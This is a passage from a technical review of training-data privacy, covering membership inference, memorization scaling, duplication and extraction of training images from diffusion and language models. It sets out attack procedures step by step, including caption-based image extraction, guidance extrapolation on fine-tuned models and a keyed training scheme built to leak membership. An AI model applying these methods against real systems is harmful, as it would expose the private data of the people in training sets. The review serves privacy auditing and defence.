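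That conclusion doesn't extend to any particular passage, because a model stores more about some passages than others. The researchers trained a model with 20 million weights on more English text than it could store, and found that it stored the most about passages with rare words. Of the 20 passages it had memorized most strongly, 17 contained text in another language, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from its first token. The researchers had removed all duplicates, so repetition can't explain the memorization. With an average of 72 bits, a model could still store almost nothing about most people and a complete record of a few.

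### Do larger models leak more?

Larger models reveal more about which examples they were trained on if the training data stay the same. Hayes and colleagues trained models of ten sizes, from 10 million to 1 billion weights, for one epoch on 8.3 million passages, and repeated the attack 16 times at each size. LiRA detected more members in larger models at every false positive rate they checked. This is expected, because capacity per passage rises from about 4 bits to about 440 over this range. The results also varied more between runs for the larger models.

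But developers usually give a larger model more data. In a second experiment, the researchers used 20 tokens per weight for every model, so capacity per passage stayed at about 72 bits. They expected LiRA to work about equally well at every size.

| Weights | Training passages | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.683 |
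| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

The results followed no clear pattern. Hayes and colleagues suggest that small differences between training runs may flip some predictions, and that 20 tokens per weight may be the wrong ratio to hold constant. A few flipped predictions could change the detection rate at a very low false positive rate, but they couldn't move the AUC from 0.689 to 0.547. Forgetting could explain a general decline with size, because all the models used batches of 128 passages, so the largest made about 400,000 updates and the one with 85 million weights made about 33,000. But it couldn't explain the recovery at 604 million weights. Until someone explains these jumps, a developer can't predict the risk of a large model from a smaller one trained at the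 same ratio.

The studies of word-for-word memorization give steadier results. In 2022, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, reported that the amount of training text a model reproduces grows with the logarithm of its size. In their 2026 study of fine-tuning, Borkar and colleagues found a somewhat different relationship. They fine-tuned five Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, on the same passages for one epoch. The share memorized followed a power law:

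share memorized ∝ (number of weights)^b

The exponent b was 0.39 for chatbot conversations, 0.43 for computer code and 0.83 for web pages. A model ten times as large therefore memorizes about 2.5, 2.7 and 6.8 times as many passages, respectively. These estimates are rough because they come from only five model sizes. For code, the plausible range is 1.4 to 5 times.

All three exponents are below 1, so memorization grew more slowly than capacity would. The two measures needn't match. Capacity is measured in bits, while these tests count only passages that a model can complete exactly, and the models were trained too little to fill their capacity.

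The 14-billion-weight model also memorized 93% to 95% of the passages that the smallest one did. Using a smaller model would therefore protect many people whose text only the large model memorizes, but not those whose text even a small model memorizes. Similarly, wider networks began copying sooner in the diffusion models described earlier.

### Differences between model families

Model size is a poor guide to memorization when the models come from different developers. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) compared 20 open models from six families, with 160 million to 32 billion weights. They prompted each model with 32 tokens from its own training data and counted the passage as memorized if the model produced the next 32 tokens exactly.

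Within each family, larger models memorized more. In the OLMo2 family, the number of memorized passages rose from about 39,000 at 1 billion weights to 96,000 at 32 billion, on the same test passages. But memorization rates differed by up to a hundredfold between families. StarCoder had the highest rate, at nearly 10%, and the first OLMo models had the lowest. OLMo3 had a lower rate than OLMo2 at the same size, which the researchers attribute to OLMo3's larger training set.

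Several differences between these model families could affect the comparisons. StarCoder was trained only on computer code, which is repetitive, while the other families' test passages came from many kinds of text. In the one-epoch fine-tuning experiments described earlier, changing the type of text changed a single model's memorization rate about 300-fold, so text type could account for much of the gap. Developers also differ in how they filter their data and train their models.

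The kind of text that models memorized changed with size too. In the Pythia family, ordinary prose made up 5.5% of memorized passages at 1 billion weights and 8.6% at 12 billion. Code and other highly structured text made up most of the rest. Larger Pythia models also memorized passages made of less common tokens. No strict frequency threshold determined what was memorized, since models in every family memorized some rare passages and failed to memorize some common ones.

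### What happens when a text appears many times?

The Hubble models provide the cleanest measurements of the effect of repetition, because Wei and colleagues chose at random how many copies of each text to insert into the training data. The table shows the AUC of a loss threshold attack on the model with 8 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens. The non-members are texts of the same kind that the researchers held out of training.

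| Copies in the training data | Book passages | Biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A single copy of a text among 500 billion tokens was almost undetectable with this attack. With 64 copies, the attack almost always detected the text, and with 16, its success depended on the kind of text.

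The apparent threshold may be a steady increase that the AUC scale distorts. If the losses of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC of 0.556 for 4 copies of a book passage means that the centres of the curves are 0.2 standard deviations apart. The AUCs for 16 and 64 copies correspond to gaps of about 0.9 and 3.8 standard deviations, so each of these fourfold increases in copies widened the gap roughly fourfold.

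Another attack, Min-K%++, which concentrates on the tokens that were hardest for the model to predict, raised the AUC for test questions with 16 copies from 0.857 to 0.943. For questions with only one copy, no attack that Wei and colleagues tried reached an AUC above 0.58, but none of these attacks used reference models.

The effect of repetition also depends on model size. When trained on the same 500 billion tokens, the 8-billion-weight model memorized more than the 1-billion-weight model at each number of copies, and its memorization became measurable with fewer copies, so a number of copies that is safe for one model may be too many for a larger one.

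How training presents the copies also matters. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained two models with 3 billion weights on the same corpus, which contained book excerpts repeated 1 to 128 times. One model read every text from left to right. The other often had to fill in a missing middle, with the gap in a different place in each copy of an excerpt. The researchers gave each model 100 tokens of an excerpt and checked whether it had at least a 0.1% chance of producing the next 32 tokens exactly.

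With left-to-right training, the success rate rose quickly with the first copies and then more slowly. With fill-in-the-middle training, it started lower but rose in a roughly straight line, and at 128 copies it was higher than with left-to-right training. The researchers' explanation is that identical copies reinforce one continuation, while varied copies spread the learning over many partial reconstructions. The number of copies alone therefore doesn't determine the risk, even for two models of the same design and size.

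Even a passage that appears only once can get much of the effect of repetition if parts of it recur elsewhere in the data. Borkar and colleagues compared memorized passages with others that had been equally easy for the original model to learn, and counted how often their eight-token sequences occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. Among the most quickly learned mathematical web pages, the median count was about 4,700 for memorized passages and 35 for the comparison passages.

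### Why copies differ from epochs

Training for one epoch on 64 copies of a passage and training for 64 epochs on a single copy both make the model process that passage 64 times. Extra copies increase the passage's share of the training and reduce the share of every other passage, whereas extra epochs repeat the whole dataset and leave those shares unchanged.

A model with limited capacity can have ample room for a small collection of repeated texts while storing almost nothing specific about the rest of its training data. If the figure of 3.6 bits per weight, measured on far smaller models, holds for the Hubble model with 8 billion weights, that model can store about 29 billion bits. This is only 0.06 bits for each of its 500 billion training tokens, so no number of epochs would let it memorize the whole corpus. The inserted texts, counting every copy, total 80 million tokens and would take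 up only about 4% of the capacity even if they were completely random.

Copies within one epoch also recur sooner than passages repeated across epochs. Sixty-four copies spread through 500 billion tokens are about 8 billion tokens apart on average. A passage that occurs once comes back only in the second epoch, after the full 500 billion tokens, which leaves far more time for forgetting.

An average can hide the effect of duplicates. A few heavily repeated passages barely change an AUC computed over millions of members, even though those passages may be almost certain to leak. Images repeated many times in Stable Diffusion's training data pose the same problem.

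### When a non-member has a copy in the training data

Duplicates can also make it unclear what should count as a member in a membership attack. Suppose a dataset contains the same email twice, and a researcher puts one copy in the training set and holds the other out. The held-out copy counts as a non-member, even though the model has trained on identical text. An attacker who says the model has seen this email is right about the text, but the researcher records a false positive.

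Even a few such cases can distort the results. If 2% of non-members are exact copies of training texts, an attacker who can tell with certainty which texts the model has trained on will flag every member and those 2%, for a recorded FPR of 2%. To lower the FPR to 1%, the attacker has to drop half of the flagged texts at random, which reduces the TPR to 50% even though the attack made no mistakes. A rate of 2% is realistic. Morris and colleagues split a web collection that others had already deduplicated into 64-token passages, and 1% to 2% of the passages were duplicates.

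Researchers can remove exact copies, but near copies are harder to define. Wei and colleagues had this problem with ELLie, a test of whether models understand sentences with words left out. Many of its items share a first sentence and differ only in the question that follows, so they passed the check for duplicates. The researchers then randomly put some of these related items in the training data and held others back. Models trained without the inserted texts got almost none of the questions right, while models trained with them answered more than half of the held-back items correctly. The researchers concluded that they could not use ELLie to study how repetition affects memorization.

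The facts in training data may matter more for privacy than their exact wording. Wei and colleagues also trained models on biographies that another AI model had rephrased differently for every copy. Knowing only a person's name, an attacker could pick the right personal details from a list more accurately with the 8-billion-weight model trained on these versions than with the one trained on many identical copies. A model could therefore reveal what was in a person's original biography even if that biography would be a non-member by any test of matching text.

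## Is overfitting the cause of the leak?

Longer training, smaller datasets and larger models all tend to increase overfitting, and they usually make attacks more successful too, so overfitting may be the common cause. If it were the only cause, a developer could check a model for leaks by comparing its average loss on training data and on new data, and a small difference would mean the risk was low.

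### Why a gap helps the attacker

Part of this suspicion can be proved. Yeom and colleagues consider a model whose loss always lies between 0 and a limit B. The attacker computes the model's loss on a candidate record and answers "member" with probability 1 − loss/B, so a lower loss makes that answer more likely.

The true positive rate is the average of this probability over members, and the false positive rate is its average over non-members. The advantage is the difference between the two:

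advantage = (1 − average member loss / B) − (1 − average non-member loss / B)

= (average non-member loss − average member loss) / B

= generalization gap / B

Suppose the average loss is 0.5 on members and 0.8 on non-members, and B is 3. The attacker flags 1 − 0.5/3 = 83.3% of members and 1 − 0.8/3 = 73.3% of non-members. The advantage is 0.1, which is the loss gap of 0.3 divided by B.

For a classifier, the attacker can count a wrong answer as a loss of 1 and a right answer as a loss of 0, so B is 1. The attack then flags every example that the model classifies correctly, and its advantage equals the gap between the model's accuracy on training data and on new data. A classifier that correctly labels 100% of its training images and 90% of new ones gives this attacker an advantage of 0.1.

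A language model's loss has no upper limit, because the probability it gives a token can be arbitrarily close to zero. The attacker would have to cap the loss at some value B, and a high cap weakens the attack. With B at 30, a gap of 0.3 gives an advantage of only 0.01.

A threshold often works better than random answers. For models that predict a number, Yeom and colleagues derived the best threshold when the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. If the errors spread twice as widely on new data as on training data, their formula gives an advantage of 0.32.

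They also attacked image classifiers with a threshold set at the average training loss. The attack flagged more than 99% of members in all three image collections. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and is harder to classify than CIFAR-10, 87% of the flagged images were members. The share was 69% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that are easy to classify, it was 50.5%, barely better than guessing.

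Overfitting is therefore enough to give an attacker some advantage, but it may not be enough to expose any particular person. In the worked example, the attacker wrongly labels 73% of non-members as members. Carlini and colleagues tested the loss threshold attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with an accuracy gap of 8 percentage points, and the attack did no better than chance at any false positive rate below 20%.

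### A model built to leak without a gap

The theorem describes one attack, which is useless when there is no gap. Yeom and colleagues designed a malicious training procedure under which a different attack can succeed even without a gap.

The developer and the attacker share several secret keys. Each key converts an image into a picture of random-looking noise and a random-looking label. The developer converts every training image with each key and adds the results to the training set, so the model learns to predict the labels of the noise pictures. To test a candidate image, the attacker converts it with the same keys, runs the model on the noise pictures and checks whether it predicts the right labels. With ten possible labels and three keys, an image that was not in the training set matches all three labels by chance about once in a thousand times.

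The noise pictures look nothing like real images, so learning them has little effect on the model's normal task. In tests with three keys, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points. Once the networks were large enough, the accuracy gap was under 2 points on MNIST and at least 80 points on CIFAR-100, but the attacker's advantage was at least 0.9 on both.

This proves that a small gap does not guarantee privacy, but we can learn little from it about honest developers, who have no reason to train on noise. The model also overfits in a sense, because it can predict the labels of noise pictures made from members but not of those made from non-members. An auditor without the keys could not find those pictures.

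### Small gaps in honestly trained models

Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, looked for leaks in normally trained classifiers. The gap between training and test accuracy was below 1 percentage point in every model they successfully attacked. The attacker could see the classifier's probabilities but not its weights.

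Their attack is a forerunner of LiRA, but it starts by choosing whom to attack:

1. The attacker trains reference models on other data from the same source.
2. The attacker looks for records that the reference models treat differently from almost all others. A record qualifies if the attacker expects the target's training set to contain fewer than 0.1 similar records on average.
3. For each chosen record, the attacker compares the target model's loss with the reference models' losses. If the target's loss is lower than about 99% of them, the attacker answers "member".

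Long and colleagues trained 100 target models on each dataset, and each chosen record was in the training set of half of them.

| Data | Records attacked | Members detected | Accusations that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 of 20,000 | 73.9% | 93.4% |
| Breast tumour samples | 5 of 200 | 3.2% | 88.9% |
| Census records | 13 of 20,000 | 5.2% | 73.9% |

The result for the digits is strong. With a stricter threshold, the attacker still detected 24% of members and made no false accusations in 800 opportunities. The other two results are much weaker, and the tumour sample result rests on eight correct accusations and one false one.

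The accuracy gap was also a poor guide to how the risk changed. Early in training, the digit classifier was 97% accurate on training images and 96% on new ones. After ten times as much training, the figures were 99% and 98%. The gap was 1 point both times, but the share of members detected rose from 6% to 74%. The attacker chose new targets for each version, so the two detection rates are for different groups of images.

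In another test, Long and colleagues added a mild penalty on large weights, a standard way to reduce overfitting. Accuracy rounded to 99% on both training and new images. The number of images classed as vulnerable under a looser selection rule fell from 52 to 1. The attacker still detected that image in 55% of the models that had trained on it and made no false accusations.

Training on an example can leave traces that don't appear in the model's answer about that example. For one census record, the usual attack failed at the strict threshold. An attacker who instead queried 15 other records, chosen because training on the target record changed the answers to them, detected the target in 14% of the models trained on it. Comparing losses on training and new data would miss this influence.

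These experiments use accuracy to measure overfitting, but as the first section showed, a model can have a small gap between training and test accuracy and still have a large gap in loss. Long and colleagues' models may therefore have overfitted more than their accuracy suggests. The safest conclusion is that a serious leak can occur even when the accuracy gap is small.

### Memorization before overfitting in generative models

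Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) studied the same question in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, using language models with 125 million to 13 billion weights, trained on about 103 million tokens. They counted a token as memorized if it was the model's top prediction, and they took overfitting to begin in the first epoch in which perplexity on held-out text rose. By that point, larger models had generally memorized more of the training text. The paper concludes that overfitting alone can't explain why larger models memorize faster.

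Their definition of overfitting is different from a gap in loss. Suppose the average losses on training text and held-out text change as follows:

| Epoch | Training text | Held-out text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

In this invented example, the model is not yet overfitting at epoch 5 by Tirumala and colleagues' definition, because its held-out loss has not begun to rise. But there is already a gap that an attacker could use. Their measure of memorization also counts tokens the model could have predicted without training on the passage, such as the end of a common phrase. Their experiment therefore doesn't show memorization without a gap. It does suggest that a developer who waits for the held-out loss to rise before worrying about privacy may wait too long.

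In a test, a model with 355 million weights memorized nouns, names and numbers noticeably earlier than verbs and adjectives. Tirumala and colleagues suggest that nouns, names and numbers act as unique identifiers for a passage. This order is also a concern because these words make up much of what is sensitive in personal records.

As described earlier, LiRA's detection rate on diffusion models rose from 7% to nearly 100% as image quality improved during training. Nasr and colleagues warn that better future generators may be even less private.

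A model can overfit and still have a good FID. The score compares generated and real images as whole collections, so a generator that only returned copies of its training images could do very well. Nasr and colleagues' images improved with further training, so the result can't separate the effect of quality from that of training length. Their models probably had a gap between training and test loss by the end, since such a gap opens well before diffusion models start copying. The result is therefore only weak evidence that leaks can happen without overfitting, though it is good evidence that high image quality doesn't show a model protects privacy.

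### The gap is an average

A definition from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, helps to reconcile these results with Yeom and colleagues' theorem. For a classifier, the memorization of one training example is

probability of the right label after training on the whole set − probability of the right label after training on the set without that example

Averaged over all the training examples, the first term is the model's accuracy on its training data, and the second is its accuracy on examples it has not trained on. Average memorization therefore equals, in expectation, the gap between these two accuracies. The same reasoning works for loss, where the gap is the average amount by which training on an example lowers the model's loss on it.

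Suppose a classifier trains on 10,000 records and has an accuracy gap of 1 percentage point. Training might have raised the chance of a right answer by 1 point for every record, and an attacker would then learn almost nothing about anyone. Or the model might have memorized 100 labels and none of the other 9,900. Both cases produce the same gap, but the second leaves 100 people badly exposed.

A model can leak seriously even when its accuracy gap is smaller still. Long and colleagues trained each of their digit classifiers on 10,000 images, including about eight of the 16 vulnerable ones. Memorizing all eight labels would add 0.08 percentage points to the accuracy gap. If a developer measures 98% accuracy on 10,000 new images, the standard error is about 0.14 points, which is too large to detect that increase.

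When Long and colleagues say that overfitting is not necessary for a leak, they mean overfitting that is visible in the average. The model may still fit a few individual examples much better than it would have without training on them. They describe ordinary overfitting as a special case of a broader cause, the unique influence of a record on the model. The influence must be unique because if another record would have had the same effect, the attacker can't tell which of the two was in the training set.

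### Why outliers are vulnerable

An unusual record is more likely to have a unique influence because few others resemble it, so Long and colleagues chose targets with few similar records. When they relaxed that rule and attacked 127 census records instead of 13, the share of members detected fell from 5.2% to 2.2%, and the share of accusations that were correct fell from 74% to 66%.

Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in diffusion models without choosing unusual targets in advance. The CIFAR-10 images that LiRA detected most easily all looked very different from the rest of the dataset, while the hardest to detect were all duplicates.

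They also tried to extract outliers from two large image generators. They ranked training images by average distance from their 1,000 nearest neighbours, using a separate network to compare content. Imagen's developers had not found overfitting to be a problem, but the attack extracted three of the model's 500 most unusual training images, each of which appeared only once in the training data. It extracted none of Stable Diffusion's 10,000 most unusual images. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset. An unusual image is therefore at greater risk only if the model has the capacity and training to memorize it.

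*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) examined which images remain vulnerable in a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with measures against overfitting. The researchers used a loss threshold to select the members that an attacker could detect at a 1% false positive rate, then mapped how the classifier represented them. Most lay at the edges of their classes. One was a cat behind a red net, and the classifier based its answer partly on the net. Another was a truck with people riding on it, and the classifier relied on the people.

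This classifier was somewhat overfitted, although the study describes it as "non-overfitted". It was 99.85% accurate on training images and 91.78% on new ones, a gap of about 8 points. Carlini and colleagues' classifier had a similar gap and accuracy, and the loss threshold attack on it was no better than chance at a 1% false positive rate. If the same was true here, many of the selected images may not have been especially vulnerable. The attacks with reference models provide stronger evidence about outliers, because they measure how unusual the model's loss is on each example.

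### Must an accurate model memorize rare examples?

Feldman argues that a classifier may have to memorize outliers to be accurate. A collection of bird photographs contains many subpopulations, such as herons in flight or owls half hidden by leaves. Suppose a classifier can't reliably label photographs from a subpopulation until it has trained on at least one. Some subpopulations will appear exactly once in the training set. The classifier can't work out the label of such a photograph from the others, so it must memorize the label or risk getting it wrong.

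The benefit of memorizing a label depends on how common its subpopulation is. If the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all bird photographs, memorizing one label will improve about 1/n of the classifier's future answers. If it is so rare that it will hardly ever appear again, there is almost no benefit. A single example isn't enough to determine how common its subpopulation is, so the classifier has to memorize the useless labels to get the useful ones.

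Feldman turns this into a lower limit on the error:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × expected number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong

Here τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in n examples. Feldman calculates it for 50,000 training examples from 50,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law, where the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In that case τ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the training examples, or 8,500, are the only ones of their kind. A model that merely guessed their labels from ten equally common classes would get nine tenths of them wrong. The extra error would be

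8,500 × 0.9 × 0.47/50,000 ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points, on top of a minimum error of about 15%.

The argument depends on the data having a long tail, meaning that subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n make up a substantial share of the data. If they don't, τ is negligible, and the model loses almost no accuracy by not memorizing. Feldman cites evidence that common image and text collections do have long tails. The argument also requires that the model can't infer the label of a rare example from other subpopulations, and it applies to models with close to the best possible accuracy. If a developer can accept a slightly higher error, the model doesn't need to memorize as much.

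Differentially private training offers some practical evidence that preventing memorization can lower accuracy. It stops a model from memorizing individual labels, and Feldman notes that it also keeps the gap between training and test accuracy very small. But one classifier trained this way was 82.7% accurate on a dataset of house numbers, compared with 92.8% for the same model trained without privacy. Some of that loss may occur because private training adds noise, which can also make common patterns harder to learn.

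Later work has extended the theory. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes a proof that accurate learning in certain long-tailed problems requires memorizing examples that are the only ones from their subgroup. It adds that nobody knows how well such results apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features. But *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, points out that a model is likely to memorize all the examples in the tail, including some that don't help it with any test example.

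It is unclear how far any of this applies to generative models, because Feldman's theorem is about class labels. A classifier that memorizes the label of one odd photograph of a heron has stored much less than a generator that can reproduce the photograph. Nasr and colleagues suggest that the theory may extend to diffusion models, and ask whether these models outperform older generators because they memorize more, but they don't test this. Even if generators need to learn from rare examples, they may not need to store them in enough detail to reproduce them.

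### Did researchers choose overfitted targets?

Some recent work argues that overfitting is the main cause of the leak. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) examined 61 combinations of an attack and a dataset from influential papers on classifiers. For 24 combinations, the papers didn't give enough information to assess overfitting. In 27 of the other 37, the target models had accuracy gaps above 10 percentage points, often far above.

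In their review, Jebreel and colleagues distinguish unavoidable overfitting on difficult datasets from overfitting that researchers cause on purpose to help an attack. Researchers often train the target model on a small part of the available data and keep the rest, sometimes half, for reference models. A company would normally train on all of it, which would reduce overfitting. Partly for this reason, Jebreel and colleagues conclude that many published results exaggerate the threat to real systems.

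This is a good reason not to apply the headline figures from such experiments to a well-trained classifier, but it doesn't show that leaks disappear when the average gap is small. The review counts Long and colleagues' attack on handwritten digits as reliable against an accurate model that wasn't overfitted. The attack failed only one of the review's four tests of effectiveness, because the attacker had to train 50 extra models. A developer auditing its own model may be willing to do that. The review also objects that none of the datasets it examined would let an attacker infer someone's sensitive attributes with certainty, but this objection concerns the data rather than overfitting.

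The review covers only classifiers, and its criticism applies to some generative models more than others. Diffusion models are commonly trained for hundreds or thousands of epochs on small datasets, so an experiment that does this is not necessarily contrived. Large language models often train for only one epoch, and LiRA's modest average success against such models fits the view that less overfitting means less leakage. But the earlier tests on individual passages showed that some texts were easier to detect than others even in these models.

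### What an auditor can learn from a gap

A large gap is clear evidence of a leak. If an auditor measures the gap on enough examples, and the training and new data come from the same source, Yeom and colleagues' theorem gives an advantage that an attacker with access to the loss could achieve. The best attack may do much better. The table shows four versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier that Khalil and colleagues attacked using losses and other simple scores. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and label smoothing trains the network to be less than fully confident in the right answer.

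| Training method | Accuracy gap (percentage points) | Attacker's advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty and heavy dropout | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Weight penalty and light dropout | 8.1 | 15.4 |
| No special measures | 12.1 | 22.1 |
| Label smoothing | 13.5 | 37.0 |

The models rank in the same order by gap and by advantage, but the two don't grow in proportion. Between the first two rows, the gap grew by 1 point while the advantage doubled. Label smoothing added 1.4 points to the ordinary model's gap but 15 points to its advantage. Khalil and colleagues think label smoothing may leave a recognisable pattern in the model's answers about training examples, which accuracy would not reveal.

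An auditor can get a better estimate by comparing all the losses instead of their averages. In *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR*, He, Li and colleagues (2022) tested nine attacks on image classifiers of four designs, using six datasets. Attack success rose with the accuracy gap, but it followed the Jensen–Shannon distance between members and non-members much more closely. They calculated this distance from the losses or from how uncertain the model's answers were. It is zero when two distributions are identical and greatest when they don't overlap at all. For one classifier, He, Li and colleagues used it to predict an attack accuracy of 76.8%, and the actual figure was 76.0%.

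The distance can show differences that the averages don't. If half the members had losses slightly above the non-members' average and half slightly below it, the gap could be zero even though the two distributions were different. But the distance still describes the whole group, so eight exposed people among 10,000 would hardly change either it or the gap.

A small value on either measure therefore suggests that an attacker will learn little about most people in the training set, at least from the losses the auditor compared. To find out whether a particular patient with a rare disease is exposed, the auditor has to test that patient's record, for example by comparing models trained with and without it.

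## What does it take to extract training examples, and does membership risk predict it?

An auditor who tests whether a patient's record was in the training data already has the record. An extraction attacker has to recover it from the model, which is usually much harder. The difficulty depends on what the attacker starts with.

| What the attacker has | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | The attacker can generate many samples and look for ones that keep recurring |
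| Likely prompts, such as captions | The attacker can aim at particular training examples |
| Part of the example | The model may fill in the rest |
| Token probabilities | The attacker can rank possible answers without waiting for the model to write one |
| The weights | The attacker can generate without limit, change how generation works and use the loss to choose between candidates |
| A fine-tuned model and the base model it came from | The difference between the two points towards the fine-tuning data |

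### Copying images from their captions

In the founding study of extraction from diffusion models, Nasr and colleagues (2023) attacked Stable Diffusion, which was trained on 160 million captioned images. They needed only black-box access and some captions from the training set.

1. They searched the training data for near-duplicates and took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images.
2. They generated 500 images from each caption, or 175 million in total.
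3. They flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 images were nearly identical. Every image started from different random noise, so new pictures should have varied.
4. They compared the flagged images with the training images.

The third step is a membership test that doesn't need the loss. It compares images tile by tile, because whole-image distances were small even between unrelated pictures with the same grey background.

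The attack recovered 94 training images by the distance rule from the first section. Inspection by eye raised the total to 109, although the paper says this step added 13 images, which would make 107. The test's 50 most confident detections were all real copies. A recognisable person was the main subject of 58% of the extracted images.

Only about one caption in 3,200 led to a copy, even though the researchers had chosen the captions most likely to work. They then tried the 1,000 most duplicated captions from Imagen's training set and extracted 23 images, a rate about 70 times as high. The higher rate fits Imagen's greater leakage of unusual images, but it may also reflect the shorter list, since 1,000 captions can concentrate on more extreme duplicates than 350,000 can.

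Nasr and colleagues also trained 16 small diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and generated about a million images from them. These included copies of 1,280 training images, roughly 2.5% of the dataset. The models took no captions, so the researchers found the copies by comparing every output with the training set. An outsider couldn't make that comparison, so the result measures the models' copying rather than what an attacker would have found.

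A fixed distance limit didn't work on these tiny pictures because any two pictures of blue sky are close to each other. The researchers instead counted an output as a copy if it was unusually close to one training image compared with that image's 50 nearest neighbours.

They applied the same test to models that other developers had trained on all of CIFAR-10. A million outputs from each of two diffusion models contained 232 and 301 copied images, while five GANs produced between 49 and 150. The two kinds of model also tended to copy the same images. One of the researchers' own GANs copied 361 images, including 244 of the 1,280 that the diffusion models had copied. If both kinds had copied images at random, the overlap would have been about 10.

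### How much do duplicates explain?

Most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion appeared at least 100 times in its training data, though 100 copies are still less than one in a million of its training images. Nasr and colleagues searched only for heavily duplicated images, so their results don't measure how often the model copies rarer ones.

In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) compared two versions of Stable Diffusion. The developers had removed near-duplicates from the second version's training data. Webster extracted 71 exact copies of training images from the first version and at most 4 from the second. This is good evidence that removing duplicates makes training images harder to extract, although the versions may differ in other ways.

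Template copying was more persistent. Online shops often reuse one photograph of a room as a template, changing only the carpet or the picture on the wall. Software that compares whole images may not recognise these as duplicates, but the model still trains on the same room many times. Webster found 45 copies of such templates in the first version and 21 in the second.

Duplication alone doesn't guarantee copying, since researchers failed to extract most of the heavily duplicated images they tried. Webster found that the copied images were more likely to have appeared with the same caption each time. Repeating the pair may teach the model to produce that image for the caption.

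Duplicates seem to contribute less to copying when a model trains on a small dataset many times. Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10, trained a model on the rest and again generated about a million images. The number of copied images fell from 1,280 to 986, probably because these models train on every image hundreds or thousands of times even without duplicates.

### Extraction without a caption

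An attacker who has part of an image can use the model to fill in the rest. Nasr and colleagues hid the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 images and generated 5,000 completions of each. They ranked the completions by the target model's loss divided by the loss of a shadow model that had not trained on the image. The ten top-ranked completions were much closer to the original when the target model had trained on it. This attack requires access to the model's weights, or at least to its loss.

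Recent attacks try to recover training images without using captions or any part of the images. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) describes one called SIDE, which sorts a model's outputs into groups and then steers generation towards each group instead of using captions.

Their own method starts from any image, adds noise, has the model remove it, and repeats this up to 10,000 times. Most images change from one round to the next, but some memorized ones stay almost the same. In one run on Stable Diffusion, an unrelated photograph turned into a room with a yellow chair and stayed that way for more than 2,000 rounds before becoming a room with a white sofa. Both were shop templates of the kind Webster described, and an earlier study had traced them to duplicated training images.

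The attacker needs gray-box access to feed partly noised images into the model. Sharma and Martiniani checked most of their Stable Diffusion results with a web image search, because the attack doesn't use the training data. On a CIFAR-10 model, the method recovered an image of a car that Nasr and colleagues had also extracted. Sharma and Martiniani published only a selection of images, so the attack's success rate is hard to compare with those of the earlier attacks. The attack may also favour the most heavily repeated images, which would make it less of a threat to a person whose photograph appears once.

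### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

People often share image generators they have fine-tuned on a few pictures and usually name the base model, so an attacker can download both. Fine-tuning shifts the base model's output towards the new pictures but normally stops before fully matching them. In *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025) extrapolate this shift to estimate what a model that fully matched the pictures would produce.

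They assume that the fine-tuned model's distribution of images is a blend of two others:

fine-tuned distribution ∝ (base distribution)^(1 − λ) × (distribution of the new pictures)^λ

Here λ is between 0 and 1 and rises with more fine-tuning. Solving for the new pictures gives a rule for each denoising step, with w = 1/λ:

noise estimate = fine-tuned estimate + (w − 1) × (fine-tuned estimate − base estimate)

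Suppose the base model estimates the noise in one pixel as 0.40 and the fine-tuned model estimates it as 0.50. With w = 3, the attacker uses 0.50 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.70. An attacker who knows the caption uses a slightly different rule, comparing the fine-tuned model's estimate given the caption to the base model's estimate without it.

The attacker generates 50 images for every training image, groups similar ones and keeps the most typical image in each group. The table compares this attack with one that uses only the captions and the fine-tuned model. Each cell gives the share of training images recovered under a strict similarity rule, then the share under a looser one. "Full" fine-tuning changes most of the model's weights, while LoRA trains a small set of added weights.

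| Fine-tuning data | Method | Fine-tuned model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 works by one artist | Full | 3% / 11% | 6% / 22% |
| 10 works by one artist | LoRA | 0% / 1% | 1% / 5% |
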